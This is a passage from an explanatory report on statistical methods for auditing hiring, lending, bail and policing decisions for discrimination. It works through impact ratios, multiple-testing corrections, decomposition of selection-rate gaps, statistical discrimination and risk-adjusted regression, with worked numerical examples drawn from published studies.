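| 40 | 84% | 69% | 15 points | 0.82 |
| 50 | 50% | 31% | 19 points | 0.62 |
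| 60 | 16% | 7% | 9 points | 0.42 |
| 70 | 2.3% | 0.6% | 1.7 points | 0.27 |

The scores are the same in every row. A vendor that tests this system at a cut-off of 40 can report that it passes the four-fifths rule, but an employer that then interviews only people scoring above 60 will select women at less than half the rate of men. As the cut-off rises, the ratio keeps getting worse, while the difference first grows and then shrinks. An employer that became more selective could therefore report a smaller difference but a worse ratio.

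An employer may even be able to find a cut-off with no gap. If men's and women's scores are both normally distributed around 50, with standard deviations of 10 for men and 5 for women, a cut-off of 50 selects half of each group. A cut-off of 60 selects 16% of men and 2% of women. Raghavan and Kim warn that an employer could choose its cut-off to equalise selection rates while the underlying ranking still favours one group, which matters if a recruiter later works from the ranking.

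The two groups' average scores would not reveal the problem either, because they are equal. *Retiring ΔDP* (2023) proposes measures that are zero only when the selection rates match at every possible cut-off. One is the area between the two groups' cumulative score curves, which amounts to the average size of the gap across all cut-offs. Such a measure suits a vendor whose customers will choose different cut-offs. For an employer with a fixed cut-off, most of that average comes from cut-offs it does not use. A graph of the ratio against the cut-off, like the one in *Quantifying fairness and discrimination in predictive models* (2022), shows the ratio at the employer's cut-off and how quickly it changes nearby.

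### Several groups and many jobs

An auditor comparing several groups uses the one with the highest selection rate as the benchmark, but that group's rate may be the highest partly by chance. Suppose four groups of 50 applicants each have an underlying selection rate of 30%. The highest and lowest observed rates will differ by about 13 points on average, enough to fail the four-fifths rule. A chi-squared test can first check all the groups together, by measuring how far the counts depart from those expected if every group had the same rate. If the result is significant, the auditor can then compare pairs of groups.

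Testing many jobs raises the same difficulty. If an employer has the same underlying rates for men and women in 20 jobs, and an auditor tests each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 64%. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction deals with this in three steps, which *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) sets out:

1. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest.
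2. Find the largest k for which the k-th p-value is no more than (k/m) × α, where α is the tolerated share of false alarms.
3. Flag the results with the k smallest p-values.

Suppose ten jobs have p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.014, 0.019, 0.030 and 0.045, and four above 0.05. With α at 5%, the limits rise in steps of 0.005. The fourth p-value, 0.019, is below its limit of 0.020, and every larger p-value is above its limit, so the auditor flags the first four jobs. These include the job with a p-value of 0.012, even though that p-value is above its limit of 0.010. Testing each job separately at 5% would flag six. The stricter Bonferroni correction, which divides 5% by the number of tests, would flag one.

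In the study of 1,746 positions, the correction reduced the number flagged for adverse impact against Hispanic applicants from 46 to 6. Bommasani and colleagues note that the uncorrected results may matter just as much for enforcement, because the EEOC could choose which employers to investigate. An agency looking for leads can tolerate false positives that would be unacceptable in a published accusation.

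An auditor who calculates a confidence interval for every group can widen the intervals so that, with a chosen probability, all of them contain the true values. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) does this for groups of criminal defendants defined by race, sex and age. Its example compares how often predictions of reoffending were right, which requires knowing who reoffended.

A gap that remains significant after correction for multiple tests may still come from an unrepresentative sample. *AgentFairBench* (2026) tested AI agents on invented applicants whose names suggested different races and sexes. One of 34 comparisons had an impact ratio below 0.8: a hiring agent selected 50.0% of applicants with White male names and 64.6% of those with Black female names, a ratio of 0.774. The study's main test, which was separate, also found a difference there that remained significant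 after correction for multiple tests. The correction did not apply to the ratio, which does not account for chance. Because the researchers handpicked the 24 profiles behind both results, they treat the ratio as a reason to investigate further, not as a finding about a system in use.

### What significance establishes

If an auditor has records for every applicant, the 10-point gap in the interview example is the exact gap for that hiring round, with no sampling error. The significance test checks whether a process that gave men and women the same chance of selection could easily have produced those counts. A z of 3.5 means that such a process would be unlikely to produce them. The test assumes that applications are independent. If some people applied several times and received the same answer each time, the pool contains less information than its size suggests, and z is too high.

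The p-value of 0.0004 is also not the probability that the employer treated men and women equally. The null hypothesis in the formula is only that the selection rates are equal, although Raghavan and Kim at one point describe it as the claim that a practice is not discriminatory. They say elsewhere that a statistical test does not establish whether discrimination occurred. An employer that rejected capable women and an employer whose male applicants were better qualified could have identical counts, and therefore the same z, p-value and confidence interval. A larger sample would make chance an even less likely explanation for either employer's gap, but it would not help an auditor tell the two employers apart.

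## Why the same gap fits both equal and unequal treatment

Two such different employers can have identical counts because a selection rate combines three quantities: how many of a group's members are qualified, how often the employer selects those who are, and how often it selects those who are not. Let q be the group's qualification rate, t the selection rate of its qualified members and f the selection rate of its unqualified members. Out of 1,000 applicants, 1,000q are qualified, and the employer selects a share t of them. The other 1,000(1 − q) are unqualified, and it selects a share f of them. The group's selection rate s is therefore

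s = tq + f(1 − q) = f + (t − f)q

This is only arithmetic, so it holds for every decision-maker, fair or prejudiced. The difference t − f measures how closely the decisions follow qualifications. It is 1 if the employer selects every qualified applicant and nobody else, and 0 if it selects applicants at random.

Treatment is equal if t and f are each the same in both groups. An auditor who has only the decisions and the group labels knows two numbers, s_A and s_B. These give two equations, which are not enough to determine the six unknowns (q, t and f for each group).

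### Three explanations for a 16-point gap

Suppose an employer selects 40% of group A and 24% of group B. In group A, 60% of applicants are qualified, and the employer selects 60% of the qualified and 10% of the unqualified. At least three explanations for group B's lower rate fit these figures.

| | Qualification rate (q) | Selection rate of the qualified (t) | Selection rate of the unqualified (f) | Overall selection rate (s) |
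|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 60% | 60% | 10% | 40% |
| Group B, if treatment is equal | 28% | 60% | 10% | 24% |
| Group B, if qualifications are equal | 60% | 36% | 6% | 24% |
| Group B, if the employer favours it | 10% | 80% | 17.8% | 24% |

The employer selects 400 of the 1,000 applicants in group A and 240 of the 1,000 in group B. In A, 600 applicants are qualified, and each has a 60% chance of being selected. Treatment could be equal if B has only 280 qualified applicants and each has the same 60% chance. If B also has 600 qualified applicants, the employer rejects 384 of them, compared with 240 in A. The employer could also be favouring B, if only 100 of B's applicants are qualified and it selects 80 of them along with 160 who are not.

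The impact ratio is 0.60 and z is 7.7 under all three accounts. Someone who took those figures as proof of bias against B would be right if qualifications are equal, wrong if treatment is equal, and wrong about the direction of the bias if the employer favours B.

The same ambiguity affects any pair of selection rates. If 40% of group A and 24% of group B are qualified, an employer with perfect judgement selects exactly those applicants, so its selection rates are 40% and 24%. An employer that ignores qualifications could produce the same rates with a lottery that gives each applicant from A a 40% chance and each applicant from B a 24% chance, however well qualified either group is. Selection rates alone therefore cannot rule out equal treatment or equal qualifications.

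It helps very little to assume that qualified applicants are selected at least as often as unqualified ones from their own group. The selection rate s is an average of t and f, so under that assumption t is at least s. A qualified applicant's chance of selection is then between 40% and 100% in group A and between 24% and 100% in group B. Qualified applicants in A could be as much as 76 percentage points more likely to be selected than those in B, or as much as 60 points less likely.

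Researchers who study lending and policing have long known of this difficulty. They call a comparison of decision rates a benchmark test. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) describes the test's weakness as the "qualified pool" or "denominator" problem.

### Dividing the gap into two parts

If someone did know all six quantities, they could divide the gap into a part due to qualifications and a part due to treatment:

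s_A − s_B = (t_A − f_A)(q_A − q_B) + [q_B(t_A − t_B) + (1 − q_B)(f_A − f_B)]

The term before the square brackets is the gap that would remain if the employer treated B as it treats A. The expression in brackets is the effect of treating B differently. The table applies the formula to the three accounts above and adds an employer with no gap.

| | Part due to qualifications | Part due to treatment | Gap |
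|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment is equal | 16 points | 0 | 16 points |
| Qualifications are equal | 0 | 16 points | 16 points |
| The employer favours B | 25 points | −9 points | 16 points |
| Selection rates are equal but treatment is not | −15 points | 15 points | 0 |

In the last row, 90% of group B is qualified, and the employer selects 43.3% of the qualified and 10% of the unqualified. Out of 1,000 applicants from B, the employer selects 390 qualified people and 10 unqualified ones, so B's selection rate is 40%, the same as A's. Qualified applicants from A have a 60% chance of being selected, compared with 43.3% for those from B, but the overall rates are equal because a larger share of B is qualified. An auditor who looked only for a gap in selection rates would therefore clear this employer despite the unequal treatment of qualified applicants.

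The division depends partly on which group supplies the weights. The formula multiplies the difference in qualification rates by A's t − f. If it used B's t − f instead, and A's qualification rate in the brackets, then for the employer that favours B, the part due to qualifications would be 31 points rather than 25, and the part due to treatment would be −15 rather than −9. The parts would still add up to 16 and keep the same signs. An auditor who reports what share of a gap comes from qualifications should therefore state the weights.

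The formula also shows why the bank in the first section could equalise its selection rates and both error rates only by choosing at random. If t and f are the same in both groups, the bracketed part is zero and the gap is (t − f)(q_A − q_B). That product is zero only if the qualification rates are equal or if t equals f, which means that decisions are unrelated to qualifications. So when qualification rates differ, any employer that treats people equally and has some ability to recognise qualified applicants will produce a gap.

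### Cut-offs on estimated probability

The calculations so far treat t and f as given, without modelling how a decision-maker arrives at them. Economists and statisticians usually assume that the decision-maker uses the available information to estimate each person's probability of being qualified, then selects everyone above a cut-off. In Gaebler and Goel (2024), *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, for example, a bank lends to applicants whose estimated probability of repayment is above the cut-off. Gaebler and Goel follow the economist Gary Becker in defining discrimination as using different cut-offs for different groups. Under this definition, a bank discriminates if it requires a 70% chance of repayment from one group and 50% from another.

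A group's selection rate is then the share of its members whose estimated probability is above the cut-off. It depends on the cut-off and on how the estimates are distributed within the group, and an auditor sees neither. In one of Gaebler and Goel's illustrations, the bank uses a 50% cut-off for everyone but lends to 50% of one group and 38% of the other, because the two groups' estimates have different distributions.

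Simoiu and colleagues give a more striking pair of examples, about police searches of drivers. Officers estimate the probability that a driver is carrying contraband and search those above the cut-off for the driver's group. Selection here means being searched, so a lower cut-off is worse for the driver. Red drivers face the lower cut-off in one example and blue drivers in the other, but each group's search rate is the same in both. The last two rows of the table follow from the probability curves the researchers used.

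| | Red drivers face the lower cut-off: red | Red drivers face the lower cut-off: blue | Blue drivers face the lower cut-off: red | Blue drivers face the lower cut-off: blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off for a search | 30% | 35% | 30% | 25% |
| Drivers searched | 71% | 64% | 71% | 64% |
| Searches that find contraband | 39% | 44% | 39% | 44% |
| Drivers carrying contraband | 35% | 39% | 35% | 34% |
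| Drivers without contraband who are searched | 67% | 59% | 67% | 54% |

The search rates suggest discrimination against red drivers in both cases. By Becker's definition, that is correct when red drivers face the lower cut-off, but when blue drivers face it, the discrimination is against them. The searches also have the same success rates in both cases, so even outcome data for the people searched would not distinguish the two without further assumptions.

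In the case where blue drivers face the lower cut-off, officers' estimates of their risk are much more spread out. Officers can recognise many blue drivers as low-risk and leave them alone, which lowers the search rate despite the lower cut-off. Simoiu and colleagues consider this ordinary. For example, innocent members of a group that expects mistreatment may be as nervous as guilty ones, which makes the two harder to tell apart.

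The last row shows that officers search 67% of innocent red drivers and 54% of innocent blue drivers even when blue drivers face the lower cut-off. Under the definition of unequal treatment used here, which compares people who are alike in fact, innocent red drivers are worse off in both examples. Whether the cut-offs were the same is a separate question from whether equally qualified people had the same chance, and neither can be answered from the search rates.

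### When one group is harder to assess

A gap can arise even when the groups are equally qualified and the employer uses one cut-off. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (Patty and Penn, 2022) gives an example in which half of the men and half of the women are qualified. A test passes 80% of qualified men and 20% of unqualified men, but 60% of qualified women and 40% of unqualified women. Half of each group therefore passes, but 80% of the men who pass are qualified, compared with 60% of the women who pass.

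The employer gains 1 from hiring a qualified person and loses 2 from hiring an unqualified one, so it hires only people with at least a two-thirds chance of being qualified. It hires every man who passes and no women. The selection rates are 50% for men and 0% for women, even though the groups are equally qualified and the employer applies the same two-thirds threshold to everyone.

If an unqualified hire cost the employer only 1, the cut-off would be one-half and the employer would hire everyone who passed. The gap would fall from 50 points to zero. But qualified women would still have a 60% chance of being hired and qualified men an 80% chance, because the test would identify qualified women no better than before.

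The same thing happens with continuous scores. Suppose ability in groups A and B follows the same bell curve, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The employer has a test score for each applicant, which is the person's ability plus random error, and the error is larger for B. A sensible employer does not take a score at face value. It makes a best estimate by moving the score towards the group's average:

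best estimate = r × score + (1 − r) × group average

Here r is the test's reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from ability rather than error. If r is 0.81 for A and 0.36 for B, a score of 2 becomes an estimate of 1.62 for a member of A and 0.72 for a member of B. The estimates have a mean of 0 in both groups and standard deviations of 0.9 for A and 0.6 for B. With a cut-off of 1, the employer selects 13.3% of A and 4.8% of B.

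A cut-off of −1 reverses the gap, and the employer selects 86.7% of A and 95.2% of B, because B's estimates stay closer to the average. Few members of B look outstanding, which hurts the group when places are scarce, but the group does better when the employer rejects only the weakest applicants, since few of its members look that weak. At a cut-off of 2, the rates are about 1.3% for A and 0.04% for B, a ratio of roughly 30 to 1. *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action* (Fang and Moro, 2010) describes a model by Cornell and Welch in which the probability that the more accurately assessed group takes every place approaches one as the number of candidates per place grows.

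The direction also depends on whether the employer adjusts for reliability. In *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance*, Emelianov, Gast and colleagues (2020) compare an employer that ranks applicants by best estimate with one that ranks them by score, perhaps because it doesn't know that one group's scores are noisier. Error spreads scores out, so the group with noisier scores has more people at both extremes. Emelianov and colleagues prove that when the employer selects fewer than half of all applicants, ranking by score favours the group with noisier scores, while ranking by best estimate favours the other group. When it selects more than half, both results reverse.

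The table shows both methods for the two groups above at a cut-off of 1. "Qualified" means having a true ability above 1, as about 16% of each group does.

| | Best estimates: A | Best estimates: B | Raw scores: A | Raw scores: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants selected | 13.3% | 4.8% | 18.4% | 27.4% |
| Qualified applicants selected | 66% | 19% | 79% | 64% |
| Unqualified applicants selected | 3% | 2% | 7% | 20% |

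With raw scores, B has a higher selection rate than A (27.4% versus 18.4%), but qualified members of B are less likely to be selected than qualified members of A. The extra places go to unqualified members of B whose scores were too high by luck. An auditor who saw only the two selection rates might conclude that the employer was unfair to A.

Unequal accuracy can come from the applicants or from the people judging them. Emelianov and colleagues suggest that firms may be worse at assessing women for top executive jobs because they have seen few women in those jobs. Only one of France's 40 largest companies had a female chief executive between 2016 and 2020. College recruiters may also understand grades from their own country's schools better than grades from abroad.

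### Whether statistical discrimination is unequal treatment

In economics, statistical discrimination means using a visible characteristic, such as race or sex, as a stand-in for something relevant that the decision-maker cannot see. The idea goes back to Edmund Phelps's 1972 article *The Statistical Theory of Racism and Sexism*, and the formula for the best estimate comes from his model. The employer in that model has no dislike of any group and uses group membership because doing so improves its predictions.

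Fang and Moro distinguish two versions of the model. In one, the test is equally reliable for everyone, but the groups differ in average ability. In the other, the groups have the same average ability, but the test is less reliable for one of them. For most of his article, Phelps assumed that the test was more reliable for Black workers. Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, found that assumption unappealing because the SAT, a college entrance test, predicted grades less reliably for Black students than for white students.

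Unequal reliability does not make average pay unequal in Phelps's model, because the group with the less reliable test is paid less at high scores and more at low ones. A hiring cut-off removes the gains, since people with low scores aren't hired whatever their group. In an extreme case described by Aigner and Cain, a test measures white workers' ability perfectly but carries no information about Black workers' ability, and hiring costs make an average worker slightly unprofitable to employ. The employer hires half of the white workers and none of the Black workers, although the two groups' abilities are identical.

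A difference in average qualifications can also produce a larger gap in hiring, which the simple account of equal treatment leaves out. Patty and Penn describe a test that shows whether some applicants are qualified but gives unclear results for the rest. Suppose that the result is clear for half of each group, that 70% of women and 50% of men are qualified, and that the employer again requires a two-thirds chance that an applicant is qualified. A woman with an unclear result has a 70% chance of being qualified, so the employer hires her. A man with the same result has a 50% chance, so the employer rejects him. The employer hires 85% of the women and 25% of the men, turning a 20-point difference in qualifications into a 60-point gap in hiring. All qualified women get the job, but only half of the qualified men do.

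An employer that ignored sex would instead reject everyone with an unclear result, because with equal numbers of men and women, a person with that result would have a 60% chance of being qualified. It would hire 35% of women and 25% of men, including half of the qualified people in each group. This treats the groups equally, and the remaining 10-point gap comes entirely from differences in qualifications.

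Whether statistical discrimination counts as unfair depends on which people one compares. Becker's definition excludes it, because the employer requires the same estimated probability from everyone. Fang and Moro reserve the term "economic discrimination" for different pay at the same expected productivity, which excludes Phelps's employers too. Aigner and Cain compare each group's average pay with its average productivity, so they see no economic discrimination when pay differs in line with real differences in average ability, even though a Black worker in that case earns less than an equally able white worker. They do see it when equally able groups fare differently because of a poor test, whether or not the employer is prejudiced.

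Under the definition used here, statistical discrimination is unequal treatment whenever equally qualified people have different chances of being selected. This happens in every example above except the one where the employer ignores sex. Statistical discrimination usually also involves using group membership directly. For example, Patty and Penn's employer would have hired a rejected man with an unclear result if he had been a woman. The employer that ranks raw scores doesn't use group membership directly, but it still treats people unequally because its test is less accurate for B.

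Even if this is unequal treatment, the employer may not be to blame. It may have no better test, and a decision that uses all the available information may be the best it can make. But employers have some choice over how accurate their tests are. Aigner and Cain point out that a large penalty for one group should give firms a reason to develop tests that work better for it. Gaebler and Goel suggest that unequal accuracy might be a sign of intent to discriminate. In redlining, American lenders ignored good evidence of individual creditworthiness and so could justify refusing loans to racial minorities. A lender that ignores such evidence will find those applicants hard to tell apart, and can then truthfully say that it used the same cut-off for everyone.

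### Assumptions that make the gap informative

The two equations become more useful once an auditor has outside information about qualification rates. The simplest assumption is that the rates are equal. The part of the gap due to qualifications is then zero, which leaves

s_A − s_B = q(t_A − t_B) + (1 − q)(f_A − f_B)

Any gap too large to be chance is then evidence of unequal treatment, even if nobody knows q. The size of the gap is the average difference in treatment between equally qualified people. A gap of zero does not show equal treatment, because differences among the qualified and the unqualified can cancel out. When Patty and Penn's employer hires everyone who passes, the gap is zero because qualified women do 20 points worse than qualified men and unqualified women do 20 points better than unqualified men.

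The assumption has to be true of the people in the pool. Even if men and women in general are equally capable of a job, the men and women who apply for it may not be, for instance if only the most confident women apply.

A weaker assumption can be enough. Suppose treatment is equal and qualified people have the better chance. Then s_A − f = (t − f)q_A and s_B − f = (t − f)q_B, and dividing one by the other gives

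q_B / q_A = (s_B − f) / (s_A − f) ≤ s_B / s_A

Subtracting the same f from both selection rates can only lower their ratio. Equal treatment therefore cannot produce an impact ratio lower than the ratio of the qualification rates. It also cannot produce a gap larger than the difference in qualification rates, because t − f is at most 1. If the selection rates are 40% for A and 24% for B, equal treatment requires B's qualification rate to be no more than 60% of A's and at least 16 points lower. An auditor with good evidence that the qualification rates are closer than that can conclude that treatment is unequal without knowing which applicants were qualified.

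In the interview example, 37.5% of the women could do the job well and the impact ratio is two-thirds. Equal treatment is possible only if at least 56.25% of the men could do the job well. If a skills survey of similar applicants showed that about 45% of the men could do the job well, the employer could not explain the gap by qualifications alone.

It is still easier to show that treatment is unequal than to show which group it disadvantages. If qualified people are selected at least as often as unqualified people in their own group, their selection rate t is at least the group's overall rate s and at most s/q or 100%, whichever is lower, where q is the share of the group that is qualified. The table uses these limits to bound the advantage of qualified members of A over qualified members of B when the groups' selection rates are 40% and 24%.

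| What the auditor assumes | Advantage of qualified members of A (t_A − t_B) |
|---|---|
| Nothing about qualification rates | −60 to 76 points |
| Both qualification rates are between 50% and 60% | −8 to 56 points |
| Both qualification rates are 60% | 0 to 43 points |
| Both are between 50% and 60%, and the employer selects at most 10% of unqualified people in each group | 12 to 47 points |

If both rates are between 50% and 60%, equal treatment is impossible, because B's rate would be at least 83% of A's. But qualified members of B could still be 8 points better off than those of A. This would happen if the employer chose members of A by lottery but picked only qualified members of B. Unqualified members of A would gain instead. Ruling this out requires a limit on f as well as q. The bounds also ignore chance, so an auditor with few applicants would need to widen them.

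Bail decisions in New York City show how qualification rates can help explain a gap. Judges released white defendants more often than Black defendants, which could reflect different risks of misconduct before trial or different treatment of people with the same risk. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020) show that the error in comparing release rates depends on each group's average risk. If "qualified" means that a defendant would not commit misconduct, this average is one minus the group's qualification rate. They estimated the averages without knowing each defendant's risk, by using the nearly random assignment of cases to judges. In the 2022 version, they attribute about two-thirds of the gap in release rates to the decisions rather than to differences in risk.

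That estimate covers unequal treatment from any source. To separate the sources, Arnold and colleagues had to add a more detailed statistical model with further assumptions. Using this model, they attributed the unequal treatment to both racial bias and statistical discrimination. They traced the statistical discrimination to Black defendants' higher average risk and to less precise information about their risk.

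## Comparing people with similar recorded qualifications

An auditor who cannot tell which applicants were qualified can still compare people whose records look alike. The conditional gap is the selection-rate gap among people with the same recorded characteristics, such as the same credit score or degree. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018), in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, write that researchers have tested for bias this way in hundreds of studies in fields including education, employment, policing and medicine.

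Suppose a lender's records place each applicant in a high or a low credit band.

| | Group A | Group B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants in the high band | 70% | 40% | 30 points |
| High-band applicants approved | 90% | 88% | 2 points |
| Low-band applicants approved | 50% | 44% | 6 points |
| All applicants approved | 78% | 61.6% | 16.4 points |

The conditional gap is 2 points in the high band and 6 points in the low band. Both are much smaller than the overall gap because a larger share of A's applicants are in the high band, where approval is more likely. Similarly, women's applications to Berkeley were concentrated in selective departments, which widened the pooled gap.

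### Dividing the gap by composition and approval rates

If the lender approved B's applicants at A's rates, it would approve 90% of the 40% in the high band and 50% of the 60% in the low band, or 66% overall. That is 12 points below A's 78%, because a smaller share of B's applicants is in the high band. The other 4.4 points of the gap, from 66% down to B's actual 61.6%, come from B's lower approval rates within the bands.

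In general, let w be the share of a group in a given band, a the group's approval rate in that band, and a* a reference approval rate for the band. Adding up over all the bands gives

s_A − s_B = Σ(w_A − w_B)a* + Σ[w_A(a_A − a*) + w_B(a* − a_B)]

The first sum is the part due to composition, which researchers usually call "explained". The second is the part due to different approval rates, which they call "unexplained". If a* is set equal to A's approval rates, the first sum is 12 points and the second is 4.4 points.

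This calculation is often called the Kitagawa-Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2023) trace its history in *Oaxaca-Blinder Meets Kitagawa*. The sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa published a version in 1955 for questions such as how much of the difference between two populations' death rates comes from differences in age. In 1973, Alan Blinder and Ronald Oaxaca separately published versions for differences in average wages, using regression equations, which estimate how an outcome changes with each recorded characteristic.

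Regression is useful because lenders record many characteristics and few applicants match on all of them. Researchers fit one equation for each group and use the coefficients in place of the approval rates in the formula. If they only want an average conditional gap, they can fit a single equation to everyone, with group membership as one of the characteristics. Oaxaca and Sierminska object to the name "Kitagawa-Oaxaca-Blinder" because Kitagawa's method is a special case of Oaxaca-Blinder. The two give identical answers when the outcome is yes or no, the characteristics are categories and the regression is linear. Kitagawa's method needs only the rates and shares in each category, so a lender could supply the figures without disclosing individual records.

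The size of each part depends on the reference rates. With B's approval rates as the reference, composition accounts for 13.2 points and different rates for 3.2. Kitagawa used the average of the two groups' rates, which gives 12.6 and 3.8 points. Some researchers report a third part for the interaction between the two differences. If B supplies both the reference rates and the reference shares, composition accounts for 13.2 points, different rates for 4.4 and the interaction for −1.2.

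The choice of reference rates matters little here because credit band affects approval similarly in both groups. If the lender instead approved 61.6% of B's applicants in each band, the overall gap would still be 16.4 points. Composition would again account for 12 of those points with A's rates as the reference, but for none with B's rates, because being in the high band would not raise a B applicant's chance of approval.

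The calculation using A's rates measures how much B would gain from being treated like A, which is 4.4 points. The calculation using B's rates measures how much A would lose from being treated like B, which in the second example is all 16.4 points.

### Leaving out a factor the lender saw

Even a correct decomposition can mislead if the lender had information that is missing from the auditor's data. Jung and colleagues give the example of payment history. Suppose that, in the low band, the lender approves 70% of applicants with a clean payment history and 30% of the others, regardless of group. If 50% of A's low-band applicants and 35% of B's have clean histories, the approval rates are 50% and 44%, as in the table.

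The high band could work the same way. If the lender approves 95% of applicants with clean histories and 75% of the others, and if 75% of A's high-band applicants and 65% of B's have clean histories, the approval rates are 90% for A and 88% for B. Payment history would then account for all of the unexplained 4.4 points.

Statisticians call this error omitted-variable bias, and it can also hide unequal treatment. If B's applicants had better payment histories than A's, equal treatment would have given B's applicants higher approval rates within each band, so the conditional gap would understate their disadvantage. Jung and colleagues regard this bias as the normal situation, since researchers can rarely measure everything a decision-maker considered.

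### Controlling for too much

Controlling for every available characteristic creates the opposite problem. The legal scholar Ian Ayres illustrated this with the Griggs case, which concerned a power company's diploma requirement. A regression that controlled for diplomas could make the racial gap shrink or disappear, even though the diploma requirement was the practice in dispute. Ayres called this error included-variable bias.

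In *Measuring Disparate Impact in Human and Machine Decisions*, Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues present a small model of the case. A company promotes only workers with diplomas, and their chance of promotion rises steadily with experience, from 0 to 100%. Black and white workers have the same average experience. If 70% of white workers and 30% of Black workers have diplomas, the company promotes 35% of white workers and 15% of Black workers.

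The gap is zero among workers with the same experience and diploma status, but averages 20 points among workers with the same experience regardless of diploma. The zero gap correctly shows that the company did not use race directly. But if a diploma has no bearing on the job, the company's promotion rate is on average 20 points lower for Black workers than for equally qualified white workers.

Controlling for a characteristic can also hide discrimination that operates through it. In redlining, lenders refused mortgages to people from minority neighbourhoods. Comparing applicants from the same neighbourhood would show little or no racial gap, because the lenders discriminated by choosing which neighbourhoods to refuse.

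Many characteristics are harder to classify. A postcode can stand in for race where neighbourhoods are segregated, but it may also contain information about the value of a house. An analyst therefore risks omitted-variable bias by leaving it out and included-variable bias by including it. Ayres suggested including such characteristics but limiting how much weight the regression could give them. Jung and colleagues reply that such a limit is difficult to choose and defend.

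### Adjusting for estimated risk only

The alternative that Jung and colleagues propose is to let each characteristic count only as far as it predicts the outcome the decision-maker cares about. They call the method risk-adjusted regression, and it has three steps:

1. Estimate each person's risk, such as the chance of default, from all the recorded information.
2. Compare how often the groups receive the decision at the same estimated risk, with no other controls.
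3. Calculate how much the result could change if the decision-maker had used information missing from the records.

The first step includes race and sex, even though the test is meant to detect discrimination. Jung and colleagues explain that women reoffend less often than men with similar criminal records, so a model that left out sex would overestimate women's risk. In the Griggs model, a diploma that did not predict job performance would have no effect on the estimates, and the 20-point gap would remain.

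They applied the method to 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York between 2008 and 2011. Officers may frisk a stopped person if they believe the person has a weapon. Police frisked 44% of the white pedestrians they stopped, 57% of the Black pedestrians and 58% of the Hispanic pedestrians. The table gives each group's odds of being frisked as a multiple of white pedestrians' odds, where the odds are the share frisked divided by the share not frisked.

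| What the comparison controls for | Black pedestrians | Hispanic pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Everything recorded before the frisk, except hair and eye colour | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Estimated chance of carrying a weapon | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Estimated chance of carrying a weapon, and location | 2.0 | 1.6 |

Controlling for everything in the records made the disparity look small because the records include items such as "furtive movements", which officers noted at different rates for different races but which predicted weapons poorly. Adjusting for risk alone made the disparity larger than the raw figure. By the model's estimates, 2.7% of the white pedestrians officers stopped were carrying weapons, compared with 1.5% of the Black and 1.7% of the Hispanic pedestrians. If officers had frisked people according to risk, they would have frisked white pedestrians at the highest rate.

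Jung and colleagues tested the method on simulated stops, where they knew the true disparities. Race had no direct effect on the simulated decisions to frisk, but the odds of being frisked were still 1.6 times as high for Black pedestrians and 1.7 times as high for Hispanic pedestrians as for white pedestrians with the same risk. The regression that controlled for everything found almost no disparity, while the risk-adjusted regression came close to the true figures.

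For the third step, the researchers assumed that officers had noticed some unrecorded factor that tripled both the odds of a frisk and the odds of finding a weapon. Even under this assumption, Black and Hispanic pedestrians were more likely to be frisked than white pedestrians with the same risk. Tripling the odds was a judgement supported by a test on simulated data. When the researchers hid 20 important variables from the data, allowing for a factor of that strength was enough to cover the resulting error.

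The method works best where a decision has one clear purpose and a measurable outcome. A frisk is meant to find weapons, but a university or an employer may want several things that nobody has measured. Researchers also fit the risk model to data on people who were frisked, so they have to assume that these people resemble those with the same records who were not frisked.

Equal estimated risk is also different from equal qualification. Patty and Penn's employer hired no women because its test was less accurate for them, but it applied the same cut-off to everyone's estimated probability. A risk-adjusted regression would therefore not count its decisions as unjustified. This makes the method closer to Becker's definition of discrimination than to the definition of unequal treatment used here.

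### How much of the mortgage gap remains

Mortgage lending has some of the best data for comparing similar applicants. Under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act, many US lenders report their applications, their decisions and applicants' race to the government, but for decades they did not have to report credit scores. For a 1996 study of Boston, Munnell and colleagues obtained more detailed information from lenders. After controlling for it, they found that lenders denied Black and Hispanic applicants about 8 percentage points more often than similar white applicants.

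Since 2018, the larger of these lenders have had to report credit scores, the size of the loan relative to the property's value, debt payments relative to income, and the recommendation of any automated underwriting system. The main systems belong to government-backed institutions and assess risk without using race or neighbourhood. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2025) repeats the comparison using the confidential version of these data.

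In the 2024 working paper, Bhutta and colleagues analysed nearly 9 million applications from 2018 and 2019 for standard 30-year loans. Lenders denied about 18% of Black applicants and about 8% of white applicants, a gap of 9.1 percentage points before rounding. The table shows how this gap changes as the researchers add controls.

| Denial rate compared with white applicants | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
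|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | +9.1 points | +2.9 points | +1.2 points |
| Same automated recommendation | +4.3 points | +1.9 points | +2.1 points |
| Same recommendation, finances, loan, area and lender | +2.0 points | +0.9 points | +1.4 points |

The recorded characteristics therefore account for more than three-quarters of the Black-white gap. On average, Black applicants had credit scores about 40 points lower than white applicants and sought to borrow more relative to their incomes and the value of the property. Whether such differences are legitimate if they result from past injustice is a separate question.

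The remaining 2-point gap is a quarter of the one Munnell and colleagues found. Because both studies used detailed controls, Bhutta and colleagues attribute the fall to lenders' better compliance with fair-lending law. But they define discrimination as treating applicants differently because of their race, so their estimate leaves out any harm from unjustified requirements that apply to everyone.

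The choice of controls greatly affects such figures. Bhutta and colleagues mention two other recent studies that did not control for credit scores; one found gaps of 7 to 10 points and the other found a gap of about 7 points. Bhutta and colleagues compare applicants to the same lender, so they would miss a disadvantage that arose because Black applicants mostly used lenders that reject more people.

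### Testing for missing factors

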